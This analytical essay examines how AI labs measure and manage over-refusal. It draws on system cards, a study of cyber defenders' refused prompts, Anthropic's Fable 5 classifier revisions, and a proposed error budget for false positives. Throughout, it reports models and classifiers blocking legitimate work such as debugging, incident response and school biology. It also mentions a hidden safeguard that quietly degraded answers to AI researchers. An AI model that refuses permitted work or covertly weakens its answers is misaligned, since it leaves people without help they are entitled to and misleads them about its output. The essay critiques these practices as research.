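OpenAI compared GPT-5's reasoning model with o3, an earlier model that it had trained to refuse. It reported that the newer model was safer, particularly on requests that could serve good or bad purposes, made less severe mistakes, and gave substantially more helpful answers. OpenAI also ran controlled experiments, which matter because GPT-5 was more capable than o3 and might have given better answers anyway.

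### What recent system cards report

Anthropic and OpenAI have both stated in writing that unhelpfulness has downsides. Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, treats overcaution as a real risk rather than a safe default. OpenAI's equivalent, the Model Spec, lists helpfulness and freedom for users among its main aims. These documents can't show how often a model refuses harmless requests, so the evidence has to come from tests.

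The main safety measure in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) is the "safe completion rate", the share of responses that don't break the company's policies. OpenAI also tests whether its models refuse legitimate requests, especially on sensitive topics. It says Astra handles harmful requests more safely than GPT-5.6 and GPT-5.5, helps more with legitimate ones, and adds fewer unnecessary or judgmental warnings. The card shows the comparison in a chart, but its text gives no over-refusal rate.

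The card also describes how Astra can refuse a broader range of requests that might have harmful uses when the user has been flagged by OpenAI as potentially high risk. The extra caution makes sense if the flag is right, but harmless users flagged by mistake would be refused more often than everyone else, which could concentrate false refusals on a few people. An over-refusal test that left out the flag wouldn't detect these extra refusals.

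Anthropic tests its models separately on harmful and benign requests and summarises both sets of results. In its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, it reports "very low rates of over-refusal" in the areas its usage policy covers and in conversations about wellbeing and bias. For Claude Opus 5, released in July, it reports over-refusal rates "among the lowest" of any recent model.

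Exact rates are more useful for comparing models than phrases such as "very low". In November 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4.5 had refused 0.23% of the benign requests in its test, compared with 0.13% for Opus 4.1 and 0.05% for Sonnet 4.5. All three rates could be called very low, but Opus 4.5 refused more than four times as often as Sonnet 4.5. Its refusals were mostly about chemical weapons, cybersecurity and human trafficking. In their statements about their 2026 models, the labs set no maximum over-refusal rate, whereas England's breast screening programme sets a limit for call-backs.

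### A profession that models often refuse

A model with a low average refusal rate can still refuse one group of people often. People who defend computer networks are a likely example, because they use many of the same words and tools as attackers. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) studies 2,390 real prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which American student teams defend live systems against professional testers playing the attackers. The researchers work at Scale AI, which supplies training data and tests to AI labs.

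*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) breaks down models' refusals by task. The models refused 12.2% of the prompts outright and gave weak, unusable answers to some others.

| Task | Refusal rate |
|---|---|
| Making a system harder to attack | 43.8% |
| Analysing malicious software | 34.3% |
| Looking for weaknesses | 22.7% |
| Responding to an attack | 18.9% |
| Reading system logs | 0% |

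Vocabulary was the strongest predictor of refusal. The models were 2.72 times as likely to refuse a prompt that contained words such as "exploit", "payload" or "bypass". They never refused requests to read logs, probably because those requests rarely require such words.

Suppose 1% of the harmless prompts in a general test come from network defenders. If a model refuses 12.2% of those prompts and 0.1% of the others, its overall refusal rate is only 0.22%, but more than half of the prompts it mistakenly refuses are from defenders. A lab could find this problem by reporting separate rates for different professions and tasks.

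Telling models that the work was authorised seemed to make them refuse more often. When the researchers removed such statements, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Campbell suggests that models treat a claim of permission as a sign that the task is dangerous. However, the researchers rewrote prompts that models had already refused, and some might have succeeded on a second attempt anyway, which may explain part of the fall. Models also have good reason not to rely on a claim that any attacker could make. Campbell proposes that the system around the model verify who has permission.

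Every prompt in the study came from a defender, so the study counts false refusals but can't show how many attackers would get help if models answered all such requests. The usual dashboard has the opposite gap, because it leaves out false refusals. Models refuse attackers too, so Campbell goes too far in writing that attackers face no equivalent constraint. But an attacker can often spend a day rewording a request, while a defender in the middle of an attack may have only minutes.

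Promptfoo, which keeps a database of research on AI security, lists the models as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. All three date from 2024, so current models might do better or worse.

### Deciding what is harmless

The same request for help with an exploit may come from a defender or an attacker. Campbell and colleagues count such a request as harmless because they know who sent it, but the model is given only the text. A tester therefore has to decide whether to label a prompt by the sender's purpose or by what a stranger could do with the answer.

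*A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends judging the content of the request. It proposes five questions:

- How much would the answer contribute to an attack?
- How much harm could that attack do?
- How technically complex is the request?
- How much would the answer help defenders?
- How often do legitimate users ask for this?

The last question is about the base rate. If nearly everyone who asks for something is a defender, a request for it is unlikely to be harmful, even if it mentions an exploit. The framework makes it easier to find where people disagree, but someone still has to decide how much weight to give each answer.

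A lab's over-refusal rate depends on which prompts it labels as harmful. If it relabels borderline prompts as harmful, the rate will fall even though the model hasn't changed. Meta's precision metric has the same weakness.

Labels can be debatable. In one example from Al Hasan and Biswas's audit, a user asked for reasons why pregnant women should have their partners make decisions for them. Al Hasan and Biswas labeled the prompt adversarial and Llama's refusal safe, but someone preparing for a debate, or trying to understand a relative's views, might call the refusal a false positive. A lab could reduce its influence over the result by having outside experts, such as doctors and security professionals, label the prompts from their own fields.

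### Old tests and missing safeguards

Public tests become less useful as models improve. A model that refuses none of XSTest's 250 harmless prompts could still refuse about 1% of similar ones, because 250 prompts are too few to rule that out. Test prompts can also end up in training data, so a model may learn to answer a question about how to kill a Python process but still refuse an unfamiliar question of the same type.

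OpenAI's older safety tests had become too easy, so it now uses difficult examples based on real conversations. It warns that error rates on these examples don't represent ordinary use, and that scores from different system cards generally can't be compared because its policies and graders change. Keeping such examples private prevents other companies from training on them, but it also means outsiders can't check the labels or run the same test on a competitor's model.

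A model can also pass an over-refusal test while its users still get many refusals, because labs often add separate safety classifiers that block requests before the model answers. OpenAI tested Astra's responses without these system-level safeguards. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two products as the same underlying model, with additional safeguards for cybersecurity and biology in Fable. A test of the model alone would give both the same over-refusal rate, even though a biologist would find Fable more restrictive. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that when the testing company Artificial Analysis evaluated the earlier Claude Fable 5, about 8% of the tasks fell back to a less capable model.

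## How Anthropic cut false positives after launching Claude Fable 5

When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, it deliberately set the model's safety classifiers to block many harmless requests, and it said so. Over the next three months, it made the classifiers stricter once and more permissive twice. Anthropic quantified several of these changes in its announcements, and outside testers checked some of the effects.

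### The launch

Fable 5 uses the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic offered only to a small group of organisations that defend computer networks or run important infrastructure. The model is very good at advanced biology and at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software, so it could help criminals and weapons programmes as well as defenders and doctors. Fable is the version for everyone else, with additional classifiers for three kinds of request: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and distillation (training a competing model on Fable's answers).

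When one of these classifiers flags a request, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Anthropic calls this a fallback. It usually does less harm than a refusal, because someone who asks what a blood test result means still gets an answer. But *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that developers who used Fable through the API, which lets other software send requests, got a refusal unless they had turned the fallback on.

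At launch, Anthropic said the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure includes both correct and mistaken blocks, and the announcement doesn't separate them, so it isn't a false positive rate. Anthropic sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus, regardless of their content.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains why the company launched Fable with a broad classifier. Waiting for a more precise one would have delayed everyone's access by weeks or months. With the broad classifier, programmers and lawyers could use Fable straight away, while people with biology questions got Opus 4.8, which they could already use.

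A precise biology classifier is hard to build because the same research can be used to cure people or to kill them. Scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. The blood pressure drug captopril came from research that isolated toxic parts of snake venom.

### The safety margin

Anthropic sets its classifiers to block some requests that it knows are probably harmless, and it calls this band of requests the safety margin. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the margin for Fable was much larger than in any earlier launch. Under Elkan's rule, a larger margin corresponds to a lower threshold for blocking a request.

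Suppose that 1,000 of every million requests look dangerous. Another 9,000 look harmless but each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being harmful, and 40,000 more each have a 1 in 20,000 chance. A margin that covers the 9,000 blocks nine harmful requests and 8,991 harmless ones. Widening it to cover the 40,000 as well blocks two more harmful requests and 39,998 more harmless ones, or about 20,000 harmless requests for each harmful one.

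This calculation understates the margin's value because the margin also protects against people who try to trick the classifier. Someone who gets slightly past the boundary reaches only the requests in the margin, which are unlikely to do much damage.

Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four categories. The penetration testers in the second row are people who attack a client's systems, with permission, to find weak points. An exploit is code that takes advantage of a weak point.

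| Category | Examples | What Anthropic intended for Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems | Block |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits | Block |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems, finding weaknesses that other models can already find | Allow many, but block a large fraction |
| Benign | Debugging, log analysis, incident response, studying malicious software | Allow |

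The categories affect what Anthropic counts as a mistake. Its *System Card* (2026) for the later Fable 5.1 describes false positives as uses that the classifier is not intended to block. A penetration tester with a signed contract is harmless, but the classifier is intended to block the request, so the block doesn't count as a false positive.

### Limits that users could not see

Fable also launched with a safeguard that applied, without notice to users, to requests about developing the most advanced AI models. According to the original system card, quoted in thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, Fable would still answer these requests, but Anthropic would limit how effective the answers were, for example by modifying the prompt. The company expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic, concentrated in fewer than 0.1% of organisations.

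Those small percentages could still mean a heavy burden for the organisations affected. If those organisations sent 0.1% of all traffic, the limits would have applied to about 30% of their requests. AI developers probably send more than an average share of traffic. If the affected organisations sent 1% of the total, the limits would have applied to 3% of their requests.

Many users were furious, and within two days Anthropic apologised and said flagged requests would visibly fall back to Opus 4.8. Part of its explanation, reproduced by Willison (2026) in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude*, was that people can probe a visible safeguard to find its boundary, so it has to be more robust, which takes time. A hidden safeguard, it said, can target requests more narrowly and produce very few false positives. The company told Fortune (2026) that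 users might see more false positives while it refined the classifiers.

The reversal may well have increased false positives, but users could now see them. Under the hidden limits, a researcher who got a poor answer could not tell whether the model had found the question difficult or Anthropic had weakened it. Researchers therefore had nothing specific to complain about, and Anthropic would have had to find its mistakes without their help. Even users outside the 0.03% could not be sure they were unaffected.

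### The stricter classifier of July

On 12 June the US government placed export controls on both models, after learning of a report that researchers had got past some of Fable's cybersecurity safeguards. The order required Anthropic to block foreign nationals from using them. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier.

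Anthropic said the behaviour in the report was routine defensive work that posed little danger, and that weaker models could do it too. It still trained the new classifier to block that behaviour, and reported that the classifier did so in more than 99% of cases. It warned that the classifier would flag harmless requests more often during ordinary coding and debugging, but did not say how much more often. Debugging is on the company's list of benign uses, so these blocks are false positives even by Anthropic's definition.

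Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* gives an outside estimate of the effect. Mercor, which produces tests and training data for AI companies, ran its tests on Fable in June and again after the model returned.

| Mercor's test | June | After the return |
|---|---|---|
| Software: integration | 61.3% | 59.3% |
| Software: finding faults from system records | 69.7% | 50.3% |
| Software overall | about 65% | 54.8% |
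| Professional-services tasks | 43.6% | 43.3% |

Almost all of the loss was on tasks where the model reads records of a running system to find faults. An attacker studying a target might read similar records, which may be why the classifier reacted to them. Opus 4.8 scored 45.3% on the software tasks. If every diverted task had earned that average score, the classifier would have had to divert about half of the tasks to cause the overall drop. Mercor doesn't report how many tasks the classifier diverted, and some of the difference could be chance, but a classifier that reacts to debugging would produce this pattern.

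Anthropic had a strong incentive to block the reported behaviour, since the government's order had taken its best model off the market for almost three weeks. But it also faced pressure from customers to block less. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests to different AI models, said his users wanted to rely less on Claude, partly because of the interventions, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026).

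### The biology correction

On 7 August Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that reduced biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in the company's tests. Anthropic trains the classifier on a written set of rules, called a constitution, that defines which content to block and which to allow. It made the change in four steps.

1. It rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses of biology in detail.
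2. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on them.
3. It produced new training data based on the revised rules.
4. It retrained the classifier and checked that it still flagged harmful requests and research that could serve either purpose.

Afterwards Fable could explain lab results and symptoms, help students with biology and support doctors with more of their clinical work. Requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a fallback model, so Fable remained unusable for professional biology research or drug development. By then the fallback for biology was Claude Opus 5, a newer model than Opus 4.8, so users lost less with each remaining false positive.

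Most of this improvement seems to have come from the classifier getting better at telling requests apart. At launch, it treated a pupil's question about cells much like a virologist's question about a pathogen, and it learned the difference from the new training data. But Anthropic's diagram also shows the boundary moving closer to the dual-use requests, so the company accepted a narrower safety margin too.

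The announcement says the new classifier would "generally trigger" on the content it was meant to catch, which is much vaguer than 85%. In July the company gave a number for detection and described false positives in words. In August it did the reverse, but readers need both numbers each time.

The 85% figure has also had two meanings. In August it referred to the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* applies it to harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. If 1,000 fallbacks had consisted of 900 elementary questions and 100 research requests, an 85% fall in the elementary ones alone would leave 235 fallbacks, about 77% fewer overall.

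The figure covers several Anthropic products, and the effect probably differs between them. People who ask a chat app about symptoms should have noticed a large change, while a scientist using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, on a virus project might have noticed very little.

### The cybersecurity correction

When Anthropic released Fable 5.1 on 1 September, it said Claude Code users could expect its cybersecurity safeguards to intervene about 60% less often per session than Fable 5's previous ones. This time the company had made the classifier more precise and begun letting people use Fable to look for weaknesses in source code.

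Fable 5.1 still diverts requests to write exploits, carry out penetration tests or search compiled programs for weaknesses. Companies usually distribute software in compiled form, so an outside attacker often has only that version, while its maintainers have the source code.

The announcement doesn't say how much of the 60% reduction in interventions came from each change. Suppose 40 of every 100 earlier interventions in Claude Code were about searching source code. Permitting those searches would remove all 40, so the classifier would need to let through only 20 of the other 60, a one-third reduction, to reach 60% overall. The announcement also says the new safeguards "block 60% fewer false positives", which is a different measure because interventions include correct blocks.

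A more precise classifier can reduce false positives without missing more attacks, whereas a change in the rules lets through requests the company used to consider too risky. The *System Card* suggests that this change gave attackers little. In a test on open-source software, the model behind Fable 5.1 found a weakness in 78.7% of trials, compared with 79.4% for Opus 5, which anyone could already use to search source code. The new model was better at turning a weakness into an exploit, earning the top score on 17 targets compared with four for Opus 5, and Anthropic kept exploit-writing blocked.

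The card also reports a test on real traffic. Anthropic sampled cybersecurity-related sessions from Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 and used a language model to pick out the purely defensive ones, such as writing secure code or responding to an attack. Fable 5.1's safeguards would have blocked significantly fewer of these sessions than Fable 5's, but more than those of Opus 5 or Claude Sonnet 5. The company says it kept a wider safety margin because Fable is better at hacking.

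It also ran the classifiers on harmful examples, and Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged essentially all of them. Sonnet 5's safeguards blocked less of the defensive work but missed some of the harmful requests to search compiled programs.

Sampling real sessions is better than waiting for complaints, because it includes users who gave up without complaining. The main weakness is that a language model chose the sessions. A session full of malicious code that a defender had pasted in for analysis might not look purely defensive, so the sample could leave out the cases that are hardest for the classifier. It would also miss people who had already stopped bringing security work to Claude.

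### From single requests to whole sessions

Fable 5.1's cybersecurity safeguards work in two stages. A small detector, called a probe, examines the model's internal activity on every request and passes on anything that looks related to cybersecurity. A separate language model then helps decide whether to block the request. The first stage can raise many false alarms if the second clears most of them. If the probe passed on 5% of harmless requests and the second stage blocked 1% of those, the system would wrongly block one in every 2,000 harmless requests.

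Anthropic modelled this system on its earlier constitutional classifiers, which learn from examples that a language model generates from written rules. Anthropic reported that the first version, described in early 2025, increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points, and that the second, described in January 2026, refused about 0.05% of harmless requests. Both versions were meant to stop mainly requests about chemical and biological weapons, a much narrower range than Fable's classifiers are meant to stop.

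A rate of 0.05% sounds negligible, but Claude Code can call the model hundreds of times while it works on one task. If each call has a 0.05% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one in 200 calls is

1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ = 9.5%

At a rate of 0.05% per call, the earlier classifiers would interrupt 0.5% of ten-call sessions and about 39% of 1,000-call sessions. That rate therefore can't be compared directly with the "fewer than 5% of sessions" for Fable. If every session ran to more than about 100 calls, the earlier classifiers would interrupt more than 5% of them.

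The calculation assumes every call carries the same independent risk for everyone, but the real risk depends on a person's work. Suppose 1,000 people each have 20 sessions, and 5% of the 20,000 sessions include a fallback. Everyone might have had one interrupted session, which would be a mild annoyance, or 50 biologists might have had all 20 of theirs interrupted while the other 950 people had none.

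Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Gates Foundation's Institute for Disease Modeling, was close to the second situation. He reported that Fable switched to Opus on the first turn of essentially every session on his account. In one of those sessions he had typed only "hello!", according to The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello ' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts*.

A small test around the time of the launch also found that the blocks were concentrated in certain subjects. The pseudonymous site seconds0 gave Fable 120 harmless multiple-choice questions from a public exam set, and Fable's classifier blocked 43. It blocked all 15 questions on high-school biology and 11 of the 15 on virology, but none on mathematics, philosophy or econometrics. With so few questions, chance could explain why school biology fared worse than virology, but not the difference between biology and mathematics.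 That difference is what one would expect, because Anthropic had chosen to divert most biology questions.

An average reduction can hide the same problem. Suppose ten users each have one coding session, one with 21 interventions and the other nine with one each. If only the worst session improved, from 21 interventions to three, interventions per session would fall by 60%, but nine of the ten users would see no change. Anthropic could also report the share of users who have fallbacks in more than half of their sessions, which would be close to zero in the mild case above and 5% in the severe one.

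### What benchmark scores show

Outside testers can measure the effect of fallbacks by scoring Fable twice, once with Opus's fallback answers included and once with every fallback counted as a failure. The testing company Vals AI did this for both versions of the model. Vals AI wrote in *Claude Fable 5* that it used the fallback because the API refused so many questions about biology and cybersecurity. The June scores in the table come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems* and the September ones from Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026).

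| Test | Score with fallback answers | Score if fallbacks count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5: Vals Index, a mix of professional tasks | 75.1% | 74.9% |
| Fable 5: GPQA Diamond, graduate-level science | 93.2% | 55.6% |
| Fable 5.1: Vals Index | 67.9% | 66.9% |
| Fable 5.1: Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 85.0% | 79.0% |
| Fable 5.1: SRE Bench, keeping computer systems running | 22.9% | 10.7% |

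Fallbacks barely affected the overall index, but in June they provided about four in ten of the correct answers on the science test. The classifiers intervened very often on that test, but this did little harm to anyone who had the fallback, because Opus got most of the blocked questions right. A developer who had not switched the fallback on would have gotten the 55.6% score.

The fallbacks seem to have hurt results more on the system-maintenance test. Even after the September correction, 195 of the 262 tasks triggered a fallback at some point. The percentages imply that Fable solved 28 of the 67 tasks it handled alone (42%), while only 32 of the other 195 succeeded (16%). The diverted tasks may have been harder, which could account for some of the difference. Anthropic lists general IT administration as a benign use, so many of these interventions were probably false positives.

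Difficult technical work makes up a much larger share of benchmarks than of everyday use, which is one reason benchmark fallback rates are far above 5%. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the June rate was about 35%. The biology company LatchBio found that Fable 5.1 refused all of its long biology tasks and nearly all of its treatment-design tasks. Anthropic probably intended most of those refusals, since it still diverts research biology, but a drug developer would have gained very little from the August correction.

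WireByte's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026) reports a contrasting result from June, when Fable attempted all 200 tasks in a test of fixing security flaws and made no safety refusals. This appears to be the test by the security company Endor Labs, which requires a model to repair real code without breaking it. Endor Labs ran Fable in Claude Code, where flagged requests go to Opus instead of being refused, so some requests could have gone to Opus without being counted. The result still suggests that defenders could get help with repairs, though perhaps not always from Fable.

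### Blocked during a live attack

Security staff reported problems from the first day. Rob T. Lee, chief AI officer at the SANS Institute, which trains security professionals, told CSO that Fable's safeguards had rerouted his routine work responding to attacks and examining the evidence they leave.

A more serious case followed in July, when an AI agent broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The company wanted to use other AI models to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked requests that contained the intruder's real commands and malicious code. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, which it ran on its own computers. According to Fortune (2026), Hugging Face later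 reported that Anthropic's Opus and Fable were the models that had refused much of the work.

Anthropic lists log analysis and incident response as benign uses, so by its own rules these blocks look like false positives. They are also very hard to avoid with a classifier that sees only text, because an attacker's commands look the same when the victim pastes them in. The fallback helped little here because Opus also refused.

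Cisco Talos, the security research group of the networking company Cisco, cites the case to argue that defenders face a "safety penalty" that attackers avoid by choosing unrestricted models. Talos says the switch to GLM-5.2 delayed the response, but it was not involved, and Hugging Face didn't say in its first account how much time it lost. Hugging Face did say that the AI analysis took hours instead of the usual days, and that running the model in-house kept stolen credentials from leaving the company. It also said the experience is not an argument against safeguards on commercial models.

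Talos is right that most organisations could not have changed models so easily during an attack. It recommends that security teams measure how often their AI models refuse them. These counts could be more accurate than Anthropic's, because a customer knows whether its work was legitimate and Anthropic usually has to guess. Customers would need to agree on what counts as a refusal before anyone could combine their figures, and those with the worst experiences would probably be the most eager to share them.

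### Access for vetted professionals

A classifier can't distinguish a defender from an attacker by the request alone, so Anthropic also checks some customers in advance and relaxes the safeguards for them. In September 2026, the Cyber Verification Program offered people who do defensive security work some Opus and Sonnet models with reduced cybersecurity safeguards, and Anthropic planned to add Mythos. The Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos 5.1 with safeguards suited to research and keeps the other safeguards in place. Anthropic developed it with the US government and had enrolled the first participants by September.

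Vetting moves part of the burden of false positives to applicants, who have to wait and satisfy the company about who they are and what they work on. A security team that first hears of the programme during an attack is too late to benefit from it. Large employers can spread the effort over many staff, but students and independent researchers can't. In September, some people could not get access at all, because Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of American organisations.

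Claude Security avoids most of these checks by restricting what the product does instead of who can use it. It uses Mythos 5.1 to scan a customer's code for weaknesses and suggest repairs, which a person then reviews. Any customer on Anthropic's enterprise plan can use it. A company that only wants to fix its own software may not need the wider access a penetration tester needs.

Ordinary users lose some privacy, as vetted users do. At the June launch, Anthropic began keeping all traffic to Fable and Mythos for 30 days, including business customers' traffic. It said it would use the data only for safety, including finding false positives, and would log every time an employee looked at it. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs a well-known reasoning test, declined to run its verified evaluations of Fable because it did not want Anthropic to hold its secret questions.

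In September, Anthropic announced an alternative for businesses that keeps the data in storage the customer controls and, by default, has the customer's own staff do any human review. Eligible customers could use Fable with no data retention until the system was ready. This gives them more privacy, but Anthropic can't simply reread their blocked requests to see which ones were harmless. An accurate count of false positives for those customers will depend on whether their reviewers record them and report the totals to Anthropic.

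## Who should answer for overcaution in an AI lab

Anthropic cut Fable's blocks again in November 2026. In early tests, Fable 5.2 blocked about 55% fewer requests than Fable 5.1, according to Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Cybersecurity blocks fell by about 60% and biology blocks by about 40%. Anthropic says the safeguards are as robust as before. But the company decided for itself when to make each correction and which figures to publish. A customer whose harmless work Fable still blocks has no way to know who accepted these false positives, or how many more it would take for that person to change the threshold.

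### What labs disclose about thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out who decides whether a powerful model is safe enough to release. It covers severe harm, which OpenAI defines as an outcome that kills or seriously injures thousands of people, or that does economic damage running to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI compiles a Safeguards Report for each model that needs one, and the Safety Advisory Group, a panel of company leaders, assesses it and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and accepts any remaining risk, but the board can reverse that decision. OpenAI said in May 2026 that the framework was still the foundation of its approach.

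OpenAI's framework barely addresses false positives. The Safeguards Report has to cover how severe harm could happen, how well the safeguards work, how much risk remains and where the evidence is weak, but not how many legitimate requests the safeguards block. OpenAI sets a minimum level of effectiveness for each safeguard but no maximum for false positives. The advisory group aims for recommendations that are "as targeted and non-disruptive as possible", and OpenAI suggests testing the precision of its monitoring, which would reveal some false alarms. But the framework names nobody who answers for false positives or who sets a classifier's threshold after release.

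Anthropic's account of Fable's return in July and its August announcement about biology both explain why the company chose wide safety margins, but neither names the person or team that sets them. Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that as of September, the company's false positive rates were lowest for biology, distillation and advanced AI development. It doesn't give the rates.

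Anthropic has different channels for reporting the two kinds of error. A researcher who finds a way past Fable's cybersecurity safeguards can submit it through a programme on HackerOne, a site where companies receive reports of security flaws, and Anthropic said it was creating a team to monitor the main channels around the clock. A user whose harmless request Fable blocks can press "Send feedback".

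### Four ways to assign responsibility

A lab could make its safety team answer for both misses and false positives. The team can already read the blocked requests, so it has the best information. It would also have a reason to build a more precise classifier, since moving the threshold can only reduce one error by increasing the other. However, the consequences for the team would be very unequal, because a serious miss could lead to lawsuits and dismissals, while 1,000 extra false positives would slightly raise a reported rate. American radiologists have targets for both errors, yet in the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium's figures they fell outside the target range for call-backs far more often than the range for cancers found. A safety team would also be judging its own blocks, and it could settle most doubtful cases in its own favour.

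If a product team were responsible for false positives, someone inside the lab would always argue for the people the classifier blocks. Google had a similar division between the developers who add features and the engineers who keep its services running. *Embracing Risk*, a chapter of Google's book on reliability, explains that the company judged the developers mainly on speed and the engineers on reliability, and that each side knew things the other didn't. Such teams usually reach an informal balance, but nobody can show that it reflects more than "the negotiating skills of the engineers involved". An AI lab would have the same problem. Its product team would also tend to argue hardest for large customers, and it might know little about the attacks that a looser threshold would let through.

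Somebody still has to choose a single threshold, so a lab could give that decision to a senior executive who takes responsibility for both missed attacks and false positives. The executive might sign a statement that the chosen setting is expected to miss about two in 100 test attacks and block about 10,000 harmless requests a week. After signing, the executive couldn't blame the safety team for the false positives or the product team for the missed attacks. OpenAI's process for severe harm is similar in that one person accepts the remaining risk, but that person doesn't have to sign for the false positives.

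An executive can fail by approving whatever the teams propose, or by overruling people who know more. Under OpenAI's framework, the chief executive can decide without the advisory group, which cannot delay the decision. Airport security shows how badly such decisions can go. After the head of DHS ended the shoe rule, the department kept the TSA leaders responsible for screening from seeing a key finding about the risk.

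An outside auditor has no sales target and didn't build the classifier. If one auditor used the same definitions at every lab, customers could compare the labs. But auditors tend to examine what their own institutions worry about. Before Fable returned in July, researchers at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested its old and new safeguards. Anthropic reported that the researchers found both extraordinarily strong, but didn't report any opinion from them about the extra false positives the new classifier would cause. A government auditor who expects blame for an attack has the same incentive to be overcautious as the safety team. An annual audit would also be too slow, since Anthropic changed Fable's classifiers four times in about four months.

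The most workable arrangement is probably to divide the responsibility. The safety team would run the classifiers, and an executive would set each threshold and answer for both the false positives and the false negatives. A small group that reports to neither safety nor sales would count the false positives, and an outside auditor would check its count. This is more bureaucracy than a young company would like, but the alternatives leave either the choice of threshold or the count to someone with a strong reason to favour one kind of error.

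### Google's error budget

The executive also needs an agreed level at which false positives become too many. Google's reliability engineers solved a similar problem with the error budget, the amount of failure that a service may have before its team must respond. The budget is whatever the service's target leaves over:

error budget = 100% − target

A service with a target of 99.9% has a budget of 0.1%, so it can be down for 43.2 of the 43,200 minutes in a 30-day month. Google usually counts failed requests instead of minutes, because some part of a worldwide service is nearly always running. With a target of 99.99%, a service that receives 2.5 million requests a day can fail 250 of them.

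Product managers set the reliability target, and an automatic monitoring system measures the result, so neither the developers nor the reliability engineers can dispute it. Developers can release new features until they have used up the error budget, which is the amount of unreliability the target allows. Releases then stop while the teams work on reliability. Developers who are close to the limit start asking for more testing themselves, because they don't want their next launch blocked. Google warns that this works only if the reliability engineers have the authority to stop launches.

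Google's engineers try to exceed a 99.99% reliability target, but not by much, because extra reliability slows down new features and most users wouldn't notice it. Each further precaution looks like an improvement to a reliability team without an error budget (a set amount of acceptable downtime), just as it does to a safety team that counts only the problems it catches.

*Example Error Budget Policy* (Thurgood, 2018) shows what the agreement looks like in writing. The policy covers an invented game service and lists its author, its approver and a review date. If errors over the previous four weeks exceed the budget, the team halts all releases except urgent repairs and security fixes. If a single incident uses more than 20% of the budget, the team must investigate it and commit to fixing the cause. Disputes about the calculation go to the chief technology officer. Thurgood says the policy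 isn't a punishment, which matters because people who expect punishment have a reason to hide errors.

### A budget for false positives

Suppose an AI lab receives 10 million legitimate requests a week and allows its safeguards to wrongly block up to 0.1% of them, a budget of 10,000 false positives. With only a single total, the lab could concentrate all of them on a few professions, so it needs a separate limit for each kind of work. The table shows one way to divide the budget, with invented results for one week.

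| Kind of work | Legitimate requests | Limit | False positives allowed | Actual false positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday use | 9,000,000 | 0.02% | 1,800 | 1,200 |
| Programming and IT | 800,000 | 0.4% | 3,200 | 2,400 |
| Network defence | 100,000 | 3% | 3,000 | 4,800 |
| Health care and biology teaching | 80,000 | 1% | 800 | 500 |
| Professional biology | 20,000 | 6% | 1,200 | 900 |
| Total | 10,000,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 | 9,800 |

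The lab is within its total budget for false positives, but it wrongly blocks network defenders' requests 60% more often than their limit allows. That limit is already 30 times the overall limit of 0.1%, because defenders' requests resemble an attacker's. If the lab applied the 0.1% limit to defenders too, it could block only 100 of their requests a week, and it would probably have to let many attacks through to stay within that limit.

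The lab will often have to infer the user's kind of work from the conversation. It could check these inferences against accounts whose owners have proved their profession, although people who go through vetting may not be typical of their field.

A written policy for the network-defence budget could adapt Thurgood's rules:

- **Owner.** The executive who signs for the cybersecurity threshold also answers for this budget.
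- **Review date.** The lab reconsiders the limit every three months, and whenever it releases a more capable model.
- **Exceeding the limit.** If false positives exceed the budget over four weeks, the lab stops making the cybersecurity classifier broader and assigns engineers to make it more precise.
- **Emergencies.** The safety team can still block a newly discovered attack method, but the new block expires after 30 days unless the owner renews it.
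- **Single changes.** If one change to the classifier uses more than 20% of the four-week budget, or 2,400 false positives, the team investigates and publishes its findings inside the company.
- **Disputes.** The chief executive settles disagreements about the count.

In July, the emergency rule would have let Anthropic release its stricter classifier as quickly as it did. The company would then have had to make the classifier more precise within a month or explain why it needed longer.

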